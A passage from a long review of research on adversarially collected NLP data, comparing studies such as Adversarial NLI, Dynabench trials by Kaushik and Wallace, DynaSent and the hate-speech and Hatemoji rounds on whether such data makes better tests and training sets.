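Kiela and colleagues had already answered part of this. Testing on old rounds and ordinary datasets puts the seven easy skills back into the test. Using several models with different architectures in the loop makes it harder for one model's quirks to dominate. They concede that nobody can put future models in the loop, and hope that a mixed group of good current models is close enough. They also say that *Adversarial NLI* doesn't show "dramatically different results across models". That is a fairly generous reading, given how badly the attacked RoBERTa models did compared with BERT.

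The ideal way to find out how much the choice of attacked model matters would be to collect the same test many times, each time against a different model, but that is very expensive with human writers. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used adversarial filtering instead. They filtered each of four existing test sets once for each of 18 models, using that model's internal representations of the text to identify and remove easy examples. They then ranked all 18 models on the remaining examples.

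Filtering with stronger models left harder tests. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI set, but none scored above 45% on the examples left after filtering with the strongest model, where guessing gets about 33%. The rankings also changed a lot with the choice of filtering model. A model usually fell several places, and never rose, when the filter was built on the same pretrained model as it was. Human annotators had disagreed most about the remaining examples, so the rankings depended heavily on the least certain labels.

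Some of the instability is noise, since a few lucky answers can change a model's rank when 18 models score within ten points of each other. On the two multiple-choice datasets, where scores stayed further from chance, better models still tended to rank higher, though the exact order varied.

It's less clear how much of this applies to tests that people write, because annotators, unlike a filter, can invent new examples. Phang and colleagues also ran the models on *Adversarial NLI* and AdversarialQA. These tests were harder for every model, but stronger models generally still did better on them. The attacked model's performance dropped more than the others', as it had in Nie and colleagues' own results. Phang and colleagues draw no strong conclusion because they had so few datasets to compare. They advise researchers to test a wide range of models and never to judge a test's difficulty by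 the score of the model it was built to fool.

Bowman and Dahl do see a place for human attackers in occasional competitions, where people would try to fool each of several systems and the organisers would compare how hard that was. They suggest an ordinary fixed test for everyday use. The competitions would avoid the unfairness that Phang and colleagues measured, since every system would face attacks aimed at it. They would also suit the fooling rate, which makes most sense for comparing systems that the same people attacked at the same time.

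### How far can repeated rounds go?

A benchmark can also lead developers to build better models, even if its rankings are imperfect. Shirali and colleagues study this use mathematically and find that three rounds and a vote can cut an error rate of *ε* to the order of *ε*². This result depends on how often different models make the same mistake.

If training were perfect, a model would never fail on anything in its training data. Each model's mistakes would go into the training data for later models, which would not repeat them. No two models would share a mistake, so in a majority vote of three, at least two would be right on every input and the error would be zero.

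Real training leaves some errors. Suppose a model may fail on a fraction *ε* of its training mixture, and *ε* is 10%. After ten rounds, the mixture contains the original data and ten batches of failures, each making up about 9% of the total. A new model could get every example in one of those batches wrong and still be within the 10% limit. Old mistakes can therefore come back, and several models can share them. Shirali and colleagues prove that in some cases, however many rounds there are and however the organisers weight the data and the votes, the error never falls below *ε*²/8, which is 0.125% when *ε* is 10%.

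A more elaborate design can reduce the error to the order of *ε*³, or roughly 0.1% instead of 1% if constant factors are ignored. The organisers run three rounds, let the three resulting models vote, and have annotators attack the combined system. They do this three times and take a final vote. But the nine rounds of collection have to run one after another, and Shirali and colleagues doubt that a deeper version would be practical.

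The lower limit is a worst case, because the proof constructs an unlucky sequence of models and doesn't rule out lucky ones. To see how often bad luck occurs, Shirali and colleagues simulated the loop without people, using SNLI and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They kept only examples that a base model had classified correctly, so that a perfect score was possible. They repeatedly trained a new model and gave more weight to the examples it got wrong. Over 100 runs on the photographs and 50 on SNLI, the average error of the combined vote levelled off above zero. On the photographs, runs that were doing well tended to stay ahead of the others, so adding rounds helped little.

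When they proposed Dynabench, Kiela and colleagues considered the risk that models would forget earlier lessons and repeat old mistakes as annotators concentrated on new weaknesses. They argued that annotators will fix any bias "in the limit" as long as earlier rounds still count. In Shirali and colleagues' model, however, progress can stop even though earlier rounds count.

Two of the theory's assumptions bias its predictions in opposite directions. It assumes that annotators find every error and never mislabel anything, which real annotators can't match, so real collections should do worse than predicted. But it also keeps *ε* the same in every round, whereas in practice developers replace the model with a better one when they can, as Nie and colleagues did when they moved from BERT to RoBERTa. If *ε* shrinks between rounds, the floor drops too, although part of the improvement then comes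 from the better model.

### Fixed tests made from model failures

Many recent tests use current models to choose their questions but don't repeat the loop. The best-known example is *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), which includes only very difficult academic questions that the leading models of the time got wrong, so those models scored low by design. This selection also favours questions whose official answer is wrong, and such mistakes are harder to catch when only a few specialists can check a question.

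A fixed test set can saturate because its questions stay the same while models improve. Published rounds of an adversarial benchmark have the same problem. When GPT-3 came out in 2020, it scored barely above chance on *Adversarial NLI*. Four years later, the best models that Madaan and colleagues tried scored close to 70% on round 3's development set. Nie and colleagues wanted the dataset to be a "moving post" that wouldn't saturate, but that requires somebody to keep paying for new rounds.

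A low score also doesn't show that a test is good. Models might fail because a question needs real understanding, or because it is so vague that people fail too. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) proposes a measure called AdvScore to separate these cases. For a question *j*, it is

AdvScore(*j*) = *μ* / (1 + *δ*) × (1 + *κ*)

where *μ* is how much likelier people are than models to answer correctly, *δ* is the amount of disagreement among experts, and *κ* measures how well the question separates skilled from unskilled answerers. A dataset's score is the average over its questions.

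Suppose people have an 80% chance of answering a question and models have a 30% chance, so that *μ* is 0.5. With *δ* at 0.25 and *κ* at 0.2, the score is 0.5 / 1.25 × 1.2 = 0.48. If the experts disagree more and *δ* rises to 1, the score drops to 0.30. If people do no better than models, *μ* is 0 and so is the score, however difficult the question is. The score would usefully correct the fooling rate, which counts a question that most people can answer the same as one that only the writer and a couple of checkers agree on. The researchers also used AdvScore to reward the people who wrote questions for a new dataset, AdvQA, so that a writer gained nothing from a question that was merely obscure.

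A positive AdvScore is supposed to mean that a dataset is truly adversarial. A dataset can lose that status because *μ* depends on the models in the comparison. When models become more likely than people to answer a question correctly, the question's score turns negative, even if the question and its answer are as good as before.

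## Does one round of adversarial data beat ordinary data for training?

An adversarial dataset that has become too easy to be a useful test may still be good training data. The studies described so far don't show whether adversarial data is better for training than ordinary data, because the two kinds of examples also differed in other ways, such as the source texts or the writers' instructions. Kaushik and colleagues removed most of these differences in a large randomised trial. In that trial, models trained on the ordinary questions did better on most unrelated tests, but a smaller trial later the same year had the opposite result.

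### Three groups of writers

The trial used the first 100 words of 10,000 Wikipedia articles as passages. Crowd workers wrote five questions per passage and highlighted the answers. Kaushik and colleagues randomly assigned each worker to one of three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, a similar language model, and the third had no model to fool. Both models had been trained on 23,100 questions from a version of Natural Questions. A model's answer counted as wrong under the same 40% F1 rule as in *Beat the AI*. The 741 workers wrote about 150,000 questions, at a total cost of roughly $50,000.

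Random assignment spreads the most inventive writers roughly evenly across the groups. If workers had chosen their own task, those writers might have picked the adversarial version, and their skill alone could have made its dataset better. With hundreds of writers randomly assigned, any large difference between the groups' questions should come from the model in the loop or from the bonus for fooling it, which the third group couldn't earn.

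A later quality check may have disturbed this balance by removing more people from one group than from another. Other workers checked about a fifth of the questions, and the researchers discarded everything by any writer who got 20% or more of their checked questions wrong.

### Matching the training sets

Some passages produce more fooling questions than others, so Kaushik and colleagues matched the training sets passage by passage. Suppose that three of the five questions on a passage fooled BERT. That passage then adds three questions to each of three sets:

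- **Fooled:** the three that fooled BERT.
- **Random:** three picked at random from the five that the BERT group wrote, whether or not they fooled it.
- **Standard:** three picked at random from the five that the group with no model wrote.

Each set has 11,330 training questions on the same 3,412 passages. The three matching sets for ELECTRA have 14,556 questions each.

The fooled and random sets are more alike than their names suggest. Each passage had 3.3 questions on average, so at least about two-thirds of the questions in the random set must also have fooled BERT.

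The attackers' questions were also only slightly harder for BERT than everyone else's. Before any new training, BERT answered 29.6% of the random test questions exactly right and 32.5% of the standard ones, compared with 73.3% on its original development set. Most of the difficulty must have come from something both groups' questions shared. One likely cause is that crowd workers' questions differ from Google searches. Another is that BERT had already failed on the matched passages.

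### Results on earlier adversarial tests

Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA ten times on each set and averaged the scores. They first tested the models on the three adversarial question sets from *Beat the AI*. The table gives exact match scores for the half of the trial in which workers tried to fool BERT.

| Model | Trained on | Against BiDAF | Against BERT | Against RoBERTa |
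|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Fooled | 46.3 | 30.2 | 21.9 |
| RoBERTa | Random | 48.0 | 31.3 | 21.3 |
| RoBERTa | Standard | 40.0 | 20.0 | 12.8 |
| BERT | Fooled | 25.1 | 14.6 | 11.0 |
| BERT | Random | 29.6 | 16.4 | 12.4 |
| BERT | Standard | 30.1 | 14.0 | 9.1 |
| ELECTRA | Fooled | 29.1 | 18.8 | 13.8 |
| ELECTRA | Random | 34.8 | 22.3 | 14.8 |
| ELECTRA | Standard | 32.5 | 17.8 | 11.6 |

RoBERTa gained six to ten points from the fooling questions. The other two models gained at most about two, and both did worse on the questions written against BiDAF. In the other half of the trial, RoBERTa again gained from questions that had fooled ELECTRA. ELECTRA gained almost nothing from them on the two harder tests, much like BiDAF in *Beat the AI*.

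### Results on twelve other datasets

The main test of general robustness was a collection of twelve question-answering datasets from the 2019 MRQA contest. They include questions on news stories, textbooks, school exams and biomedical research. The scores are again exact match and come from the half of the trial where BERT was the model people tried to fool. The averages were calculated from the published figures.

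| Test | BERT: fooled | BERT: random | BERT: standard | RoBERTa: fooled | RoBERTa: random | RoBERTa: standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 23.5 | 30.3 | 35.1 | 35.6 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
| DROP | 11.5 | 14.4 | 14.6 | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| DuoRC | 20.3 | 26.7 | 31.7 | 31.4 | 36.7 | 41.1 |
| RelationExtraction | 51.5 | 61.3 | 63.2 | 67.0 | 71.0 | 72.6 |
| RACE | 15.1 | 18.4 | 19.7 | 28.2 | 31.6 | 29.5 |
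| TextbookQA | 16.7 | 21.9 | 26.0 | 25.4 | 29.8 | 35.6 |
| HotpotQA | 27.2 | 37.5 | 41.2 | 46.5 | 50.7 | 52.0 |
| Natural Questions | 28.0 | 36.7 | 39.3 | 41.6 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| NewsQA | 22.7 | 29.6 | 32.0 | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| SearchQA | 6.1 | 8.6 | 10.6 | 15.3 | 17.0 | 24.9 |
| SQuAD | 42.6 | 51.9 | 56.4 | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| TriviaQA | 16.1 | 24.7 | 28.6 | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |
| **Average** | **23.4** | **30.2** | **33.2** | **38.0** | **42.6** | **43.9** |

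BERT did better on all twelve datasets after training on standard questions than after training on questions written to fool a model. The paper reports that the difference was statistically significant on nine of them. It was more than ten points on seven, though the paper's text says six. RoBERTa and ELECTRA also did better with standard questions on eleven of the twelve.

The exception for both was DROP. Kaushik and colleagues point out that DROP's writers had also been trying to fool a model, so it is another adversarial test. DROP also requires a lot of arithmetic and counting, and the BERT group wrote more questions of that kind. In samples of 100 questions, 18 of the random set and 11 of the fooled set needed numerical reasoning, compared with 7 of the standard set. RoBERTa gained 14 points on DROP from the random set and 10 from the fooled set. The ELECTRA group wrote no more numerical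 questions than the standard group, and RoBERTa gained only 7 and 3 points from the ELECTRA group's questions. The samples are small, but they suggest that practice with numbers explains part of the exception.

The other half of the trial also favors standard questions, but the evidence is weaker. RoBERTa averaged 43.4 after training on questions that had fooled ELECTRA and 45.6 after training on the matching standard questions. BERT's scores in this half are strangely low. It got 31.5% on SQuAD after training on 14,556 standard questions, compared with 56.4% after training on 11,330 standard questions in the first half. The paper doesn't explain this, so RoBERTa's results are safer to rely on here.

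### Trying to fool a model and succeeding

Comparing the random set with the standard and fooled sets shows where the benefits and losses come from. The random set differs from the standard set only in that its writers were trying to fool BERT. The fooled set comes from the same writers and passages as the random set, and the only difference is that the researchers kept just the examples that fooled BERT.

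On the adversarial tests, RoBERTa did about equally well when trained on the fooled set or the random set, and much worse when trained on the standard set. The benefit therefore came from people trying to fool a model, whether or not they succeeded.

On the twelve other datasets, most of the drop in performance came from keeping only the examples that fooled the model. BERT's average was 3 points lower with the random set than with the standard set, and another 7 points lower with the fooled set. For RoBERTa, the two drops were 1.3 and 4.6 points. The second drop for each model probably understates the effect of selection, since most examples in the random set also fooled the model.

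Nie and colleagues found that confirmed model errors were better training data than examples the model got right. This trial compared such errors with a mixture of the two kinds. Both findings can be true, because a mixture can be better than either kind alone.

There are at least three possible reasons why adding some failed attempts helped.

One problem with adversarial data is bad questions, which tend to make up a larger share of the data when researchers keep only the questions a model gets wrong. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (2022) reports that 88.7% of adversarially written questions were valid, compared with 92.0% of standard ones. If 11% of the questions are invalid and the model gets all of those wrong, then at an overall error rate of 30%, more than a third of its errors are on invalid questions. One published example of a question that fooled the model,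 "What is Lothal and its ancient location?", combines two questions.

Another possible reason is that the set of questions that fooled the model lacks easy ones, which a model may need to learn the basic task. A third possible reason is that these questions are less varied.

The trial can't distinguish between these explanations. Kaushik and colleagues don't report how many questions in each set were invalid, and they didn't train a model on only valid fooling questions. They did count the types of question, which gives some evidence about variety.

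### How the incentive changed the questions

The counts below come from the three development sets in the BERT half of the trial, each with 1,130 questions.

| First word | Standard | Random | Fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | 416 | 492 | 587 |
| Who | 220 | 182 | 159 |
| When | 148 | 103 | 50 |

Because assignment was random, the drop from 148 to 103 "when" questions probably comes from workers avoiding dates to fool BERT, though keeping mostly the successes would also lower the count in the random set a little. The further drop from 103 to 50 can only come from selecting just the successes, since the same people wrote both sets. That selection cut the number of "when" questions at least as much as the workers' own choices did.

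The ELECTRA sets show the same pattern, with 223 questions about dates in the standard set, 157 in the random set and 86 in the fooled set. "What" questions became more common in both halves, but "what" can introduce almost any kind of question, so those counts are a poor measure of variety.

A few workers wrote trick questions that had nothing to do with the passage's meaning, such as one asking for the number one less than the largest number in the passage. The instructions prohibited such questions, and the checkers removed most of them, but some stayed in the data. Kaushik and colleagues suggest giving workers existing questions to edit, which would make it harder for them to rely on a few easy tricks.

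### Adding adversarial questions to existing data

Few developers would train a model only on questions that fooled an older one. Kiela and colleagues suggest that combining adversarial with ordinary data is "probably" wisest, because people write different kinds of examples in an adversarial setting. The trial tested this by adding each new set to the original 23,100 questions. The table gives average exact match over the twelve datasets, again calculated from the published scores.

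| Model and half of the trial | Original data only | Plus fooled | Plus random | Plus standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, questions against BERT | 20.2 | 29.3 | 33.6 | 35.4 |
| RoBERTa, questions against BERT | 46.6 | 42.2 | 47.0 | 47.7 |
| RoBERTa, questions against ELECTRA | 46.6 | 48.3 | 49.1 | 49.9 |

Standard questions were still the best addition on average, but the random set came within two points of them in every row. Combining the data kept the earlier benefit on the adversarial tests. On the questions written to fool RoBERTa, RoBERTa scored 25.2 when the BERT-fooling questions were added to its original training data, compared with 16.1 when the standard questions were added and 15.7 with the original data alone.

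Adding 11,330 questions that had fooled BERT (second row) made RoBERTa worse on ten of the twelve datasets than adding nothing. On RelationExtraction, for example, its score fell from 74.4 to 61.3. But its score on the original development set fell only from 73.5 to 72.6, so a team that tested only on its own kind of data would probably have missed the damage. Adding questions that had fooled ELECTRA didn't lower its average score, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

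(The paper also gives results for ELECTRA on combined data. Nearly all its scores with the fooled set added are identical to BERT's, which is probably a copying error.)

The amount of adversarial data may also matter. In *Effects of Human Adversarial and Affable Samples on BERT Generalization*, Elangovan, He and colleagues (2023) studied a different kind of adversarial data: pairs of nearly identical texts that had opposite labels and were not written to fool a model. They varied the number of pairs but kept the training set the same size. When BERT was trained on 500 film reviews, its accuracy on tweets rose from 70.2% with no pairs to 77.0% with pairs at a rate of 10%, then fell to 67.9% at 90%. Its accuracy on similar edited reviews kept rising, from 79.9% to 91.3%. Elangovan and colleagues suggest 10% to 30% as a rule of thumb, but RoBERTa's results were erratic, and it did best on tweets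 with no pairs.

### A smaller trial with the opposite result

In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) also randomly assigned workers to write questions with or without a model to fool. They collected 2,000 training questions under each condition and trained ELECTRA on them. The scores are F1.

| Test | Standard | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 85.7 | 85.0 |
| Against BiDAF | 43.5 | 53.0 |
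| Against BERT | 28.3 | 34.2 |
| Against RoBERTa | 21.1 | 26.9 |
| Twelve MRQA datasets, average | 52.0 | 58.8 |

Training on the adversarial questions gave higher scores on all twelve MRQA datasets, though by only 0.1 points on SQuAD. The separate SQuAD row shows a small loss, probably because the two evaluations prepared the data differently. SearchQA and DROP account for much of the lead, with gains of 20 and 15 points, but the average gain without them is still almost 5 points. After the researchers added 2,000 SQuAD questions to each training set, the adversarial set still led, with an average of 60.1 against 56.1.

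Scores from such small training sets can vary a lot, and the paper reports no significance tests for these comparisons. But in three more pairs of conditions, workers could also use questions suggested by a SQuAD-trained model. The adversarial version scored higher in all three, by 4.0, 0.7 and 5.2 points, so the overall result is unlikely to be due to chance.

The two trials handled failed attempts to fool the model differently. Bartolo and colleagues kept all valid questions, and only 1.86% of the adversarial ones had fooled the model, because it was much harder to fool than the BERT and ELECTRA models in the earlier trial. Their adversarial set is therefore most like the earlier trial's random set, and is barely affected by the selection that caused most of the harm in that trial. Three people also checked each question, while the earlier trial checked about one in five.

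That can't be the whole explanation, because the random set still did slightly worse than standard data in the larger trial. The two trials also had clearly opposite results on SearchQA. The smaller trial used longer passages and about a sixth as many questions. Bartolo and colleagues note that adversarial data tends to help more when training data is scarce, probably because the examples are more varied. A trial that varied only the amount of data could test this.

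Both trials cover only one round of data, for extractive question answering in English, with models that were current around 2020. Wallace and colleagues cite the larger trial and say it is unclear which kind of data makes models more robust in the long term.

### Evidence from newer language models

No one seems to have repeated either trial with a large language model. The closest evidence comes from experiments that select hard examples from existing data, without anyone trying to fool the model.

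Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 10,000 SNLI examples. They then replaced up to 500 examples per label with others that the fine-tuned model had got wrong, and trained again. Average accuracy on six difficult tests hardly changed, from 59.6% to 59.4%. On the third round of *Adversarial NLI*, which, unlike the training examples, people wrote to fool a model, accuracy fell from 55.4% to 52.7%.

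Bad labels are a likely reason. One of the researchers read 50 of the misclassified examples and disagreed with the label on 54% of them, compared with 4% for ordinary SNLI data. Examples on which the model was uncertain had fewer label errors (24%), and training on them raised accuracy on the difficult tests to 61.1%. That gain was statistically significant only when the researchers increased the training runs from five to twenty.

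Fine-tuning on ordinary SNLI data also lowered accuracy on the difficult tests, from 64.8% to 59.6%. BERT and RoBERTa could not do the task without fine-tuning, but a large language model already can, so training it on a narrow dataset, whether ordinary or adversarial, may do more harm than good.

Some papers report large gains from automated versions of the method. *Learning What to Fail On* (Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes Kazoom, in which a language model writes the examples. Developers keep the examples that fool the target model if three judge models confirm their labels, then mix them with the original data. RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.6% on SNLI and from 54.7% to 72.0% on MultiNLI. The starting score on MultiNLI was very low. In Stacey and colleagues' tests, a larger RoBERTa trained only on SNLI got about 85% on MultiNLI.

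Research on the difficulty of training examples in general is just as divided. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) reports that language models trained on easy questions often do as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones, and that hard questions cost more to collect and have noisier labels. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), a mathematical language model did best overall when trained on easy and hard problems together. But *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Pikus and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on only the hardest examples beat training on all of them.

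Kordi and colleagues sorted the questions in each of six datasets into ten levels of difficulty, using the results of thousands of language models, then fine-tuned seven models on one level at a time. Training usually helped most on neighbouring levels. When the training and test questions were far apart in difficulty, some models did worse than they had without fine-tuning.

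## Do many rounds change the answer?

Both randomised trials stopped after one round, so they tested only the first tricks that people thought of. Wallace and colleagues ran 20 rounds to test their idea that enough rounds would cover most of a task. On their main test, training on ordinary data worked better at first, but training on adversarial data worked better by the end. However, that test used the same passages as the training data, and the advantage disappeared on other texts.

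### Twenty rounds on ten passages

The task was a simplified form of NLI with two labels. The hypothesis either follows from the passage or it doesn't.

Annotators wrote examples for only ten passages, adding 550 per round. After 20 rounds there were 11,000 examples, or about 1,100 per passage, compared with about 15 training examples per passage in *Adversarial NLI*. Collecting enough examples to cover everything that reading English involves would be too expensive, but it's possible to get much closer to full coverage with ten passages.

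Wallace and colleagues collected three datasets in parallel: a standard one, a static one with a fixed model to attack, and a dynamic one with a model that they retrained after every round. Comparing the static data with the standard data tests whether it helps to have a model to attack, and comparing the dynamic data with the static data tests whether it also helps to improve that model between rounds. Most projects change both together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

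Experts wrote about 1,000 new test examples on the same ten passages, with no model in the loop. The test therefore doesn't consist of one model's failures or automatically favour models trained on adversarial data.

Standard data gave the best results for the first four rounds, or up to 2,200 examples. By round 20, dynamic data was ahead. The model trained on it got 84.4% of the expert test right, compared with 93.2% for people, and made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on standard data. The standard model's error rate follows from these figures. If *e* is that rate, then

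(1 − 0.26) × *e* = 15.6%, so *e* ≈ 21%

The standard model's accuracy was therefore about 79%, five or six points lower. Dynamic data closed almost 40% of the gap between the standard model and people. On a test of this size, a difference that large is unlikely to come from the choice of test questions, but it could partly reflect who happened to write each dataset, since the researchers collected each one only once.

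Standard data's early lead, when the datasets were small, is slightly at odds with Bartolo and colleagues' observation that adversarial data tends to help most when data is scarce. But the two studies used different tasks, and in this one the amount of data grew along with the number of rounds.

### The same money instead of the same number of examples

The 26% figure comes from comparing equal numbers of examples, but an adversarial example cost about twice as much as a standard one. For the price of 20 standard rounds (11,000 examples), a developer could buy about 10 dynamic rounds (5,500 examples). The dynamic data is the better purchase only if it reaches about 79% accuracy by round 10.

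A dynamic model that beats the standard model at round 10 may still be a worse use of money. Suppose 10 rounds of dynamic data cost as much as 20 rounds of standard data, and standard data gives 76% at round 10 and 79% at round 20. A dynamic model at 78% after 10 rounds would then beat the standard model trained on the same number of examples but lose to the one that cost the same.

Wallace and colleagues say that a small number of dynamic examples can be worth more than a large number of ordinary ones. They plot accuracy after each round as a curve, but their text gives no accuracy for round 10, so the exact size of any advantage at equal cost is unclear. Anyone could easily check this by training one model on the first ten dynamic rounds and another on all 20 standard rounds. Hugging Face's *dadc-limit-nli* has the three datasets, with their round numbers, and the expert test.

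### What the extra rounds added

Wallace and colleagues found that the dynamic examples were harder than the standard ones and more varied in vocabulary and sentence structure. They also contained fewer artifacts, as one would expect if retraining forces annotators to drop their old tricks. But the comparison only describes the data, so it can't show which of these differences produced the better model.

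Another possibility is that the dynamic data mainly fixed weaknesses of the attacked model. To check this, the researchers trained ALBERT, a different language model, on the same datasets. Its accuracy on the expert test was 83.1% with standard data, 84.6% with static data and 85.8% with dynamic data.

The order is encouraging, but for ALBERT the gap between standard and dynamic data is only 2.7 points, about half as large as for the attacked model. Dynamic data cut ALBERT's errors by 16%, compared with 26% for the attacked model. This is partly because ALBERT started out better and had less to gain. But dynamic data also closed a smaller share of its gap to human performance, about 27%. Some of the headline result therefore probably comes from the data suiting the model it was written to fool.

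The ALBERT results also suggest that having an opponent and improving that opponent helped about equally, adding 1.5 and 1.2 points respectively. On a test of about 1,000 examples, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

### The advantage disappears on other texts

Wallace and colleagues also tested their models on MultiNLI and on HANS, a set of sentence pairs built to catch models that rely on shared words instead of meaning. Neither test uses the ten passages. On both, the models did about equally well whichever of the three kinds of data they were trained on.

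This is a serious limit. After twenty rounds, the model was clearly better at new questions about the ten passages, but there was no clear sign that it had become better at reading in general. Ten passages may be too few to teach a general skill, however people write the examples. If so, a larger collection might show a benefit on other texts too, but it would have to be much larger. Writing 1,100 examples for one passage from each of the 536 articles in SQuAD would take about 590,000 examples for each condition.

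Equal scores are at least better than the losses in Kaushik and colleagues' one-round trial. Shirali and colleagues describe a related concern, that repeated collection will produce more and more odd examples that fool models and reduce coverage of the task. That doesn't seem to have happened here, since coverage of the ten passages apparently improved and performance on other texts was no worse than with standard data.

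### How the one-round and 20-round results fit together

The two studies seem to give opposite answers, but they mostly measured different things.

| Test | Texts | Which training data did better? |
|---|---|---|
| One-round trial, earlier adversarial questions | Different from training | Adversarial, usually |
| One-round trial, twelve unrelated datasets | Different from training | Standard, usually |
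| 20-round study, expert test, rounds 1–4 | Same as training | Standard |
| 20-round study, expert test, round 20 | Same as training | Dynamic adversarial |
| 20-round study, HANS and MultiNLI | Different from training | About equal |

The expert test and the twelve unrelated datasets are both out-of-distribution tests, but the unrelated datasets are more demanding because they also change the subject matter and style of the questions. Neither study found a general advantage for adversarial data on tests that use different texts and were not written to fool a model.

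The number of rounds also matters. If Wallace and colleagues had stopped after one round, their own test would have led them to agree with Kaushik and colleagues that standard data was better. Their result shows that an early disadvantage can reverse, but not that it would have done so in the one-round trial, where the researchers selected and checked the data differently.

The evidence suggests that more rounds help against new human attackers, since the fooling rate fell only for the retrained model. Someone who expects people to keep attacking a system would probably care most about this result, which the one-round trial didn't measure.

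### A second round of sentiment data

Several projects on Dynabench have also run more than one round. They use far more varied texts than Wallace and colleagues did but have no matching set of standard data, so they show whether models improved but not whether standard data would have worked just as well.

*DynaSent* (Potts, Wu and colleagues, 2020) contains 121,634 sentences for sentiment analysis, collected in two rounds. People wrote sentences to fool a model only in the second round, which produced about a sixth of the total. In the first, the researchers used a model to search Yelp reviews for sentences it was likely to get wrong, such as ones it called positive in one-star reviews. Five people then labelled each sentence.

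Adding the first round to the training data raised the model's F1 on that round's test from 33.3, which is chance by design, to 81.4. But F1 fell from 79.7 to 73.1 on Yelp reviews and from 76.6 to 72.5 on Amazon reviews, and it barely changed on sentences from film reviews (72.2 to 72.7).

Potts and colleagues expected some decline, because their "neutral" label means that a sentence expresses no sentiment, while the review datasets use it for any three-star review. Cuts to the training data may have mattered more. When they added the new sentences, they reduced the Yelp data from 650,000 reviews to 90,000 and the Amazon data from 3 million to 400,000. They also dropped all the two-star and four-star reviews, which the tests still include. So the losses can't be attributed to the hard sentences alone.

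In the second round, workers fooled the retrained model about 19% of the time. Potts and colleagues don't report results for a model trained on the examples from this round, so *DynaSent* is a useful dataset but provides little evidence on the value of repeated attacks.

### Four rounds of hate speech

The hate speech project on Dynabench is more informative. In *Learning from the Worst* (2020), Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues started with a RoBERTa model trained on 468,928 entries from eleven existing datasets. Twenty trained annotators then wrote 41,255 entries over four rounds of about 10,000 each.

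The instructions changed between rounds. In round 1, annotators could try anything. In round 2, the researchers gave them a list of known weaknesses to aim at, and half of the entries were edited copies with the opposite label, made, for example, by replacing a protected group with "the local council". In rounds 3 and 4, annotators based their entries on real hateful content they found online.

The table shows how often annotators fooled each model when they were trying to, and how well the model scored on each round's test set. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless entries. The test sets include entries that the attacked model got right, so that model's score isn't zero.

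| Training data | Fooling rate | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | Round 4 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing datasets | 54.7% | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| Plus round 1 | 34.3% | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| Plus rounds 1–2 | 27.8% | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| Plus rounds 1–3 | 27.7% | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |
| Round 2 only | – | 80.7 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.9 |

After one round, the model had learned to handle little beyond round 1. Its score on the round 1 test doubled, but it did no better than the original model on round 4 and slightly worse on round 3. The training seems to have only replaced some weaknesses with others.

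Training on the second round's data raised scores on the round 3 and 4 tests by about 14 points, before the model had trained on any data from those rounds. Adding the third round's data then improved scores by almost nothing, even on the round 3 test.

Two rounds were much better than one, but the last row of the table makes it hard to attribute the improvement to the number of rounds. A model trained only on round 2 did about as well on the last three tests as the model trained on everything. The improvement probably came from what the annotators did in round 2, especially the list of weaknesses and the paired edits. Multiple rounds still helped, partly because they gave the researchers a chance to improve the instructions. After round 2, for instance, the researchers banned sentences that repeated one template with a different group each time.

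The fooling rate also levelled off at just under 28%. Vidgen and colleagues think this understates the models' progress, because the annotators were getting better at fooling them. That's plausible, but no annotators were attacking an old model at the same time, so nobody can say by how much.

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) provides a test from outside the collection. It has 29 small tests based on earlier research and interviews with civil society groups. Some contain hateful statements, and others contain harmless ones that look similar, such as a sentence that quotes abuse to condemn it. Accuracy on these tests rose from 60% for the original model to 95% for the last one.

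Most of that gain came early. After round 1, the model got 91% of the hateful statements right but only 67% of the harmless ones, or about 84% overall. It flagged too much, like the classifier that Dinan and colleagues trained on offensive messages. The last model got 93% of the harmless statements right, so the later rounds mainly reduced false alarms. The paired edits are a likely reason for this improvement.

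HateCheck isn't a fully independent test. Two of the researchers worked on both projects, and Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge that the weaknesses they listed for round 2 resemble the ones HateCheck targets. They found 21 entries in their data that match HateCheck sentences apart from capitals and punctuation. That is far too few to explain a 35-point gain, but the two sets also cover similar weaknesses, which could explain a good part of it. A high score also rules out only the faults that HateCheck covers.

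### Three more rounds, with emoji

In *Hatemoji*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) continued where that project stopped. They took a model trained on all four rounds and had ten annotators attack it with messages containing emoji, for example in place of a group's name or a violent verb. The fooling rate rose by 35 percentage points to more than 60%, which was higher than at the start, when the model had no adversarial training.

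Four rounds and 41,255 entries left a large gap because hardly any of the entries contained emoji. Repeated rounds can only cover the kinds of input that annotators write.

The gap narrowed quickly. Kirk and colleagues ran three weekly rounds of about 2,000 entries each, half of them paired edits, and retrained the model after each round. They also wrote HatemojiCheck, a fixed test of 3,930 short statements. The table gives F1 for the two adversarial test sets and accuracy for the two fixed ones, all in percent.

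| Model | Emoji rounds | HatemojiCheck | Earlier text rounds | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the emoji rounds | 49.0 | 77.9 | 84.7 | 95.6 |
| After one | 76.9 | 87.9 | 83.7 | 96.1 |
| After two | 76.2 | 86.7 | 84.2 | 95.5 |
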